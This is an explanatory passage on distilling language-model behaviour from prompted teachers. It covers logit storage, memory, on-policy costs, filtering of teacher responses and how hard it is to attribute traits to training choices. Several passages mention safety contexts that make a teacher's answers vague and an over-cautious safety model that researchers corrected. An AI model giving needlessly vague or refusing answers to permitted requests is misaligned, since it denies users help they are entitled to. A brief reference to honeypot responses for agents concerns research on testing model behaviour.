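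*Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026), which applies context distillation to software agents, stored the 64 most likely tokens and the remaining probability for each of 310 million positions. This took 56 GB, or about 0.18 GB per million positions. The assumptions in the table would give 0.38 GB per million, so a compact format can halve the storage. Keeping only the top tokens biases the gradient, but adding a category for the remaining probability reduces the bias.

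DeepSeek uses the teacher's whole distribution without storing it. It saves the teacher's last internal vector at each position and recomputes the logits from that vector during training. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries of 2 bytes, a million tokens would take about 8.2 GB, 1/37 of the space needed for the full probabilities.

Memory during training is a separate limit. The logits for a single 32,768-token text, with 150,000 per position at 4 bytes each, take up almost 20 GB, and a simple program needs several arrays of that size. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) computes the same KL with less memory by processing the vocabulary in blocks and keeping only running totals. Resource limits are therefore a weaker reason to discard the full distribution than they were when Askell and colleagues stored 50 tokens per position.

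### Who writes the text, and what it costs

A developer can generate teacher-written text once and reuse it for many students. On-policy training needs new responses as the student changes, and generating them is slow because a model produces one token at a time, whereas a teacher can score a finished response in a single pass.

Long responses add engineering problems. DeepSeek's report describes one that occurs when other jobs or hardware faults interrupt the student. If the software restarted interrupted responses from the beginning, short ones would be more likely to finish, and the student would learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the student writes it, so the student can resume where it stopped.

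On-policy distillation takes less extra compute if a developer already runs reinforcement learning. Cursor's student model already writes whole coding sessions for reinforcement learning, so adding hints mainly means scoring selected turns again.

### Filtering text and filtering probabilities

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all filtered the prompted teacher's responses before training on them. They wanted a student that was better than the teacher, so they treated its responses as drafts. If $a(x,y)$ is the chance that the filter keeps response $y$ to prompt $x$, sampled-text training aims at

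$$\tilde q(y\mid x) = \frac{q(y\mid C,x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y'\mid C,x)\,a(x,y')}$$

Suppose a safety context makes 30% of the teacher's answers vague, and a filter removes nine out of ten vague answers but keeps all the others. Then 3 of every 73 remaining answers are vague, so a student trained on their text will be vague about 4% of the time. Training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities would partly undo the filter, because the teacher still assigns a probability of 30% to the opening of a vague answer. This seems to have happened in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

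To filter the probabilities themselves, the developer would have to know which tokens lead to vagueness at each position. This is easier for a word like "bear" than for a habit made up of ordinary words. It may be more practical to change the teacher first, as Wen and colleagues did with their over-cautious safety model.

Text filters can fail too. When Kutasov and colleagues selected honeypot responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, the student did worse than when they used a language model as a judge. They think the preference model was a poor measure of how well an agent behaves in such situations.

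### Tracing a trait to one choice

These documents show that a method can work at scale and sometimes what resources it requires. They rarely show which choice produced a trait, because developers change many things between models. Composer 2.5 started from the same open model as Composer 2, but Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and more complex training environments, and also added the hints. If users find that Composer 2.5 communicates better, the hints are only one possible cause.

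Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so they also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The new approach made answers to ambiguous requests safer, and it raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is good evidence for the approach as a whole. But the approach changed both the fine-tuning responses and the later reward, and neither model learned from a teacher's full probabilities, so the comparison can't show whether a different loss would have done better.

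Developers could answer part of the question by testing the model just before and just after the distillation stage, with and without the context. To compare losses, they would also need to train a second student from the same starting point on the same responses.
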